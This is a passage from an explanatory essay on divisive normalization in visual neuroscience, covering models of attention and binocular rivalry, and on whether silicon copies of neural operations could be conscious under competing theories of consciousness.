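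Dennett's distinction between personal and sub-personal explanations leaves open how the things they describe are related, and so what consciousness consists of. A functionalist can hold that a person's pain is a complicated sub-personal state, and an identity theorist can use the same analysis to look for the brain state that is identical to the pain. Elton (2000) argues in *Consciousness* that consciousness is found only at the personal level. If so, an explanation purely in terms of circuits would leave consciousness out, but circuits could still be what makes a creature conscious.

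### Operations without consciousness

Much of the classic evidence for normalization came from unconscious animals, including the anaesthetised macaques whose simple-cell responses Carandini, Heeger and Movshon fitted with the equation. Direction selectivity occurs even in isolated tissue. In 2002 Thomas Euler, Peter Detwiler and Winfried Denk recorded from rabbit retinas kept alive outside the eye and found that starburst cells prefer outward motion.

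No single operation of this kind is therefore enough for a conscious state. If direction selectivity were enough for seeing motion, a retina in a dish would see motion. That is possible, but nothing the retina does gives us a reason to believe it. The argument from anaesthesia is slightly weaker, because researchers infer from the effects of similar drugs on people that the monkeys were unconscious.

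These cases don't show whether an operation is necessary for consciousness. A conscious state without the operation would show that it isn't, but nobody has found a way to produce one without normalization, which takes place in the retina and again at several later stages. Blocking inhibition throughout the cortex wouldn't settle the matter, because it would cause seizures, and a loss of consciousness during a seizure couldn't be attributed to the loss of normalization in particular.

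An operation may also be necessary for an experience in one place and not in another. People see movement in dreams with their eyes shut, so direction selectivity in the retina cannot be necessary for every experience of motion. Direction-selective cells in the cortex are a better candidate, since damage to the brain's motion areas can leave a person unable to see movement but still able to see colours and shapes. However, such damage destroys every operation in those areas, so it doesn't show that direction selectivity is the necessary one.

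### Attention as a multiplication before the division

Attention is a better test of how far the operations reach, because it is something a whole animal does and physiologists also have an equation for it. Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, multiply each neuron's driving input by an attention gain before normalizing it. Leaving out a final threshold, the response is

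*R* = *AE* / (*S* + σ)

*E* is the input from the stimulus. *A* is 1 for neurons that represent what the animal ignores and greater than 1 for those that represent what it attends to. *S* is the average of *AE* over the normalization pool, so attention increases both the numerator and the denominator. How much one increases relative to the other depends on the size of the stimulus and on how widely the animal spreads its attention.

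If the stimulus is small and attention is spread widely, a gain of *g* multiplies everything that matters. For a contrast of *c*,

*R* = *gc* / (*gc* + σ) = *c* / (*c* + σ/*g*)

Attention then has the same effect as raising the contrast. If the stimulus is large and attention is narrow, part of the pool responds to areas the animal is ignoring, and the gain does not reach it:

*R* = *gc* / (*gc* + *bc* + σ)

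where *b*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the ignored surroundings. With *g* = 2, σ = 10% and *b* = 0.8, the two cases look quite different at high contrast.

| | 5% contrast | 80% contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Small stimulus, ignored | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Small stimulus, wide attention | 0.50 (50% more) | 0.94 (6% more) |
| Large stimulus, ignored | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Large stimulus, narrow attention | 0.42 (58% more) | 0.68 (32% more) |

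Two experiments on V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual cortex, had seemed to conflict over how attention's effect depends on contrast. In the first, attention increased responses a lot at intermediate contrasts but only modestly at high ones. In the second, the increase fell from about 80% at low contrast to a still substantial 20% or so at high contrast. The first experiment used gratings that were small compared with the patch of the scene each neuron responds to, while the stimuli in the second filled that patch. Reynolds and Heeger reproduced both patterns in a model by changing the sizes of the stimulus and the attended area and including a small amount of background firing.

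This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the modellers adjusted the constants until the curves resembled the data. Nobody had measured how widely the monkeys spread their attention, so the attended area was in effect another free constant. But the model also implied that changing the two sizes should turn one pattern into the other, and a later behavioural experiment varied both and confirmed this.

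The model also explains how attention changes a neuron's response to two competing stimuli. Suppose both have a contrast of 40%, only one drives the neuron, and σ is again 10%. For simplicity, let the pool add the two contrasts. Without attention to either stimulus, the response is 40/90 = 0.44. If attention doubles the gain of the effective stimulus, the response rises to 80/130 = 0.62, and if it doubles the gain of the other, the response falls to 40/130 = 0.31. Moving attention from the effective stimulus to the other therefore halves the response, although the light reaching the eye has not changed.

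### Houses and bodies

*The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* extended the test to object-based attention. Nineteen people lay in a scanner and looked at semi-transparent pictures of houses and human bodies, sometimes overlaid. They attended to the houses, the bodies or a coloured dot in the centre. When the pictures overlapped, participants could not select one just by attending to a different place.

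For each small volume of brain tissue in the scan, the researchers called the category that produced the stronger response "preferred". With both pictures present and attention on the preferred one, their equation was

*R* = (*aP* + *N*) / (*a* + 1 + σ)

where *P* and *N* are the inputs from the preferred and the other picture, and *a* is the strength of attention.

Normalization predicted the responses better than a weighted sum or a weighted average in all five regions examined. It also explained why attending to the preferred picture almost cancelled the effect of the other one, while attending to the other picture left much of the preferred one's effect in place. However, in the primary visual cortex, the two rival models came closer than normalization to the measured effect of shifting attention, and in a region that responds most strongly to scenes, the weighted sum came closer to this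 asymmetry between the pictures.

The normalization equation can reproduce the behavior of both rival models, so the researchers fitted each model to half of the data and tested it on the other half. They also simulated neurons that really did add or average. Normalization did not fit those simulated neurons best, so its success with the brain scans was not automatic. But both halves of the data contained the same conditions, and the pictures never varied in contrast. The experiment therefore did not test the equation's most distinctive prediction, the shift of the contrast curve, and the researchers call their results only suggestive for that reason.

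### Attention or its effects

In both studies, attention enters the equation as a number the researchers supply. The equation has no terms for choosing what to attend to, keeping attention there or using the result. Reynolds and Heeger assume that the gain comes from higher brain areas. They offer their account as a computational description of how attention changes responses in the visual cortex, without specifying a mechanism.

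The entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) treats attention as a subject selecting a target in order to respond to it. A full description names the subject, the mode of attention (such as vision or memory), the target and the response. The normalization model describes how the target gains an advantage over its competitors, but it includes no subject or response. The entry leaves open whether attention is a mechanism or is implemented by one. If it is implemented by one, normalization could be part of that mechanism without being attention.

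According to *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning* (2018), the neuroscientist Richard Krauzlis regards attention as an effect of selection processes rather than their cause. If he is right, normalization would have a larger role, because there might be no separate faculty for the gain to represent, and the competition that normalization helps to settle would be a large part of attention. In *No one knows what attention is* (2019), Hommel, Chapman and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "attention" both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. The normalization model is open to that complaint if we read it as a theory of attention, so it is safer to read it as a good model of what attention does to neurons.

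Xia, Chen and colleagues, in *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention*, review evidence that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, and the parietal cortex help shift attention towards conspicuous stimuli. Researchers could look for the missing source of the gain in these regions. But even a complete model of attention might not be a model of a conscious state. Researchers disagree about whether people are conscious only of what they attend to, and whether they can attend to something without being conscious of it.

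### When the two eyes disagree

In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows each eye a different image, such as vertical stripes to the left eye and horizontal stripes to the right. People usually see one image for a few seconds, then the other, and so on. Because the images stay the same while the experience changes, researchers can use rivalry to look for the processes that determine what someone sees.

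*Deconstructing Interocular Suppression* (Li, Carrasco and Heeger, 2015) models a related effect, in which a conspicuous image in one eye makes a clearly visible target in the other eye disappear. In the model, the conspicuous image attracts attention, which raises the gain of the neurons that respond to it and lowers the gain of those that respond to the target. Normalization then suppresses the target further, much as a mask suppresses a test grating.

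Normalization alone does not explain rivalry. When both sets of stripes go to the same eye, people tend to see a plaid. *A Model of Binocular Rivalry and Cross-orientation Suppression* simulated a conventional circuit with one normalization stage for each eye's neurons and another for neurons that combine input from both eyes. In this circuit, competition between the eyes was only slightly stronger than competition between the two parts of a plaid.

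The equation also cannot produce the switching, because constant inputs give a constant output. Models of rivalry therefore add adaptation, in which active neurons slowly tire. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* fitted an older model of this kind to recordings from mice. In a simplified form, the activity *E*₁ of the neurons for one image settles at

*E*₁ = *I*₁ − α*E*₂ − γ*H*₁

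or at zero if this is negative. *I*₁ is the input, *E*₂ the activity of the neurons for the other image, and *H*₁ a measure of tiredness that slowly approaches *E*₁. A matching equation gives *E*₂.

Let both inputs be 1, with α = 1.5 and γ = 1, and suppose the first image has just won. The first group's activity is 1, so the second group's net input is 1 − 1.5 and it stays silent. As the first group tires, its activity falls towards 0.5. Once it drops below two thirds, the inhibition it sends is less than the second group's input of 1. The second group, now rested, begins to fire and silences the first. The inhibition here is subtractive, so a brain could produce this kind of switching without division.

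*Perceptual resolution of ambiguity*, from January 2026, combines normalization with attention and adaptation. It cites evidence that when people attend to something else, their perception largely stops alternating between the two images and they see a stable mixture instead. In these models, normalization is one of at least three processes that contribute to what a person sees.

Even a neural signal that tracks perception can occur without it. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) recorded from two awake monkeys and two anaesthetized ones. They showed the monkeys an image in one eye and then added a different image in the other, which makes an awake viewer stop seeing the first. Reversing the order changes which image an awake viewer sees, even though each eye ends up with the same image as before.

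Both pairs of animals showed small differences that matched what an awake viewer would see. In the awake monkeys, the reliable differences averaged 25% of the effect of physically changing the image, compared with 28% in the anaesthetized monkeys. The comparison is imperfect because the two pairs saw different kinds of images and the awake monkeys did not report what they saw. The experiment also did not test the normalization equation. But it suggests that early visual areas can resolve part of the competition between two images even when the animal is probably not experiencing anything.

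### From the parts to the whole

No single operation is conscious, but this does not count against conscious machines, because no single neuron seems to be conscious either, yet people are. The same reasoning prompts the argument that if silicon can implement every part of a brain, it can implement the whole brain, including whatever makes it conscious.

Some properties do carry over from parts to wholes in this way. If every part of a bicycle is made of steel, so is the bicycle. Others depend on how the parts fit together, and a pile of bicycle parts cannot be ridden. For the argument to work for minds, three things have to be true:

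1. The list of parts is complete.
2. The machine connects them in the right organization.
3. The parts and their organization are enough to fix which mental states the whole has.

The list of canonical operations is far from complete. They describe how some neurons respond to some stimuli over fractions of a second, and leave out most of learning and the chemical signals that Cao emphasizes. An omission can matter a great deal, as it did in Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, which lacked electrical synapses. A defender can reply that engineers could add whatever is missing, which is reasonable for any one omission, but this reply turns the first requirement into a prediction about parts that nobody has yet identified.

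Organization is more than a wiring diagram, because small errors can grow when parts affect one another. In the earlier example of cortical cells that excite one another, a feedback fraction *w* of 0.80 amplifies the input fivefold. A copy with a *w* of 0.84, which is 5% too high, amplifies it 6.25 times, an error of 25%. When *w* is 0.95, the same 5% error raises the amplification from 20 to 400. A part that works in isolation may therefore fail in a loop, so engineers would have to test the assembled system too. More accurate parts would resolve this practical objection.

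The third requirement is different, because better engineering cannot meet it. Even if someone built a perfect working copy of a brain, whether it was conscious would depend on which theory of consciousness is right.

### Where theories of consciousness divide

Functionalist theories accept the third requirement. The best known is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It holds that many specialized processes run unconsciously and compete for access to a shared workspace. The winner's content becomes available to the rest of the system for memory, speech and planning, and this availability makes it conscious. On the usual reading, silicon with that organization would be conscious. Normalization could help decide the competition, but a chip that only normalizes has no workspace, so it would not qualify as conscious.

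Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is incompatible with the requirement if "organization" means the organization of a computation. The theory identifies consciousness with the way the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what they would do separately. On this view, consciousness depends on the hardware rather than the program. In a conventional digital computer, each circuit directly affects only a few others, so supporters of the theory conclude that the machine consists of many tiny systems with almost no integration, whatever software it runs.

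Whether a fly simulation is conscious would therefore depend, under the theory, on the causal structure of the chip running it. In Ye's version, a few circuits took turns updating all the neurons, so the chip's causal structure was very different from that of a fly's brain. A silicon chip whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do could be conscious according to the theory. The theory's objection is to premise 4 of the argument about machines, that a creature has its mental states because of the computations it performs.

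The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who set out the case for biological naturalism at length in 2025, suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. Brains evolved to keep bodies within the narrow limits that life requires, and in living cells this regulation extends down to metabolism, so there may be no clear separation between what a brain computes and what it is. Seth considers conscious machines unlikely on the present path, though he does not claim to have shown that they are impossible, and he finds them more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

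Seth's view has a weakness similar to Cao's, since it doesn't yet identify which feature of life matters or why. If the feature is regulating a body, a functionalist can treat that as one more function and give the machine a body to regulate. If it is metabolism, we need a reason to think metabolism contributes to experience and doesn't just keep the brain running.

Experiments have not shown which theory is correct. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, published tests of their rival predictions in 256 people. Some of each theory's predictions failed. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which mostly did not occur, and integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find.

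Even a clear winner would leave open whether a silicon copy of a person is conscious, because these experiments rely on people's reports of what they see. A copy with the right organization would give the same reports as the original person, as all three views predict.
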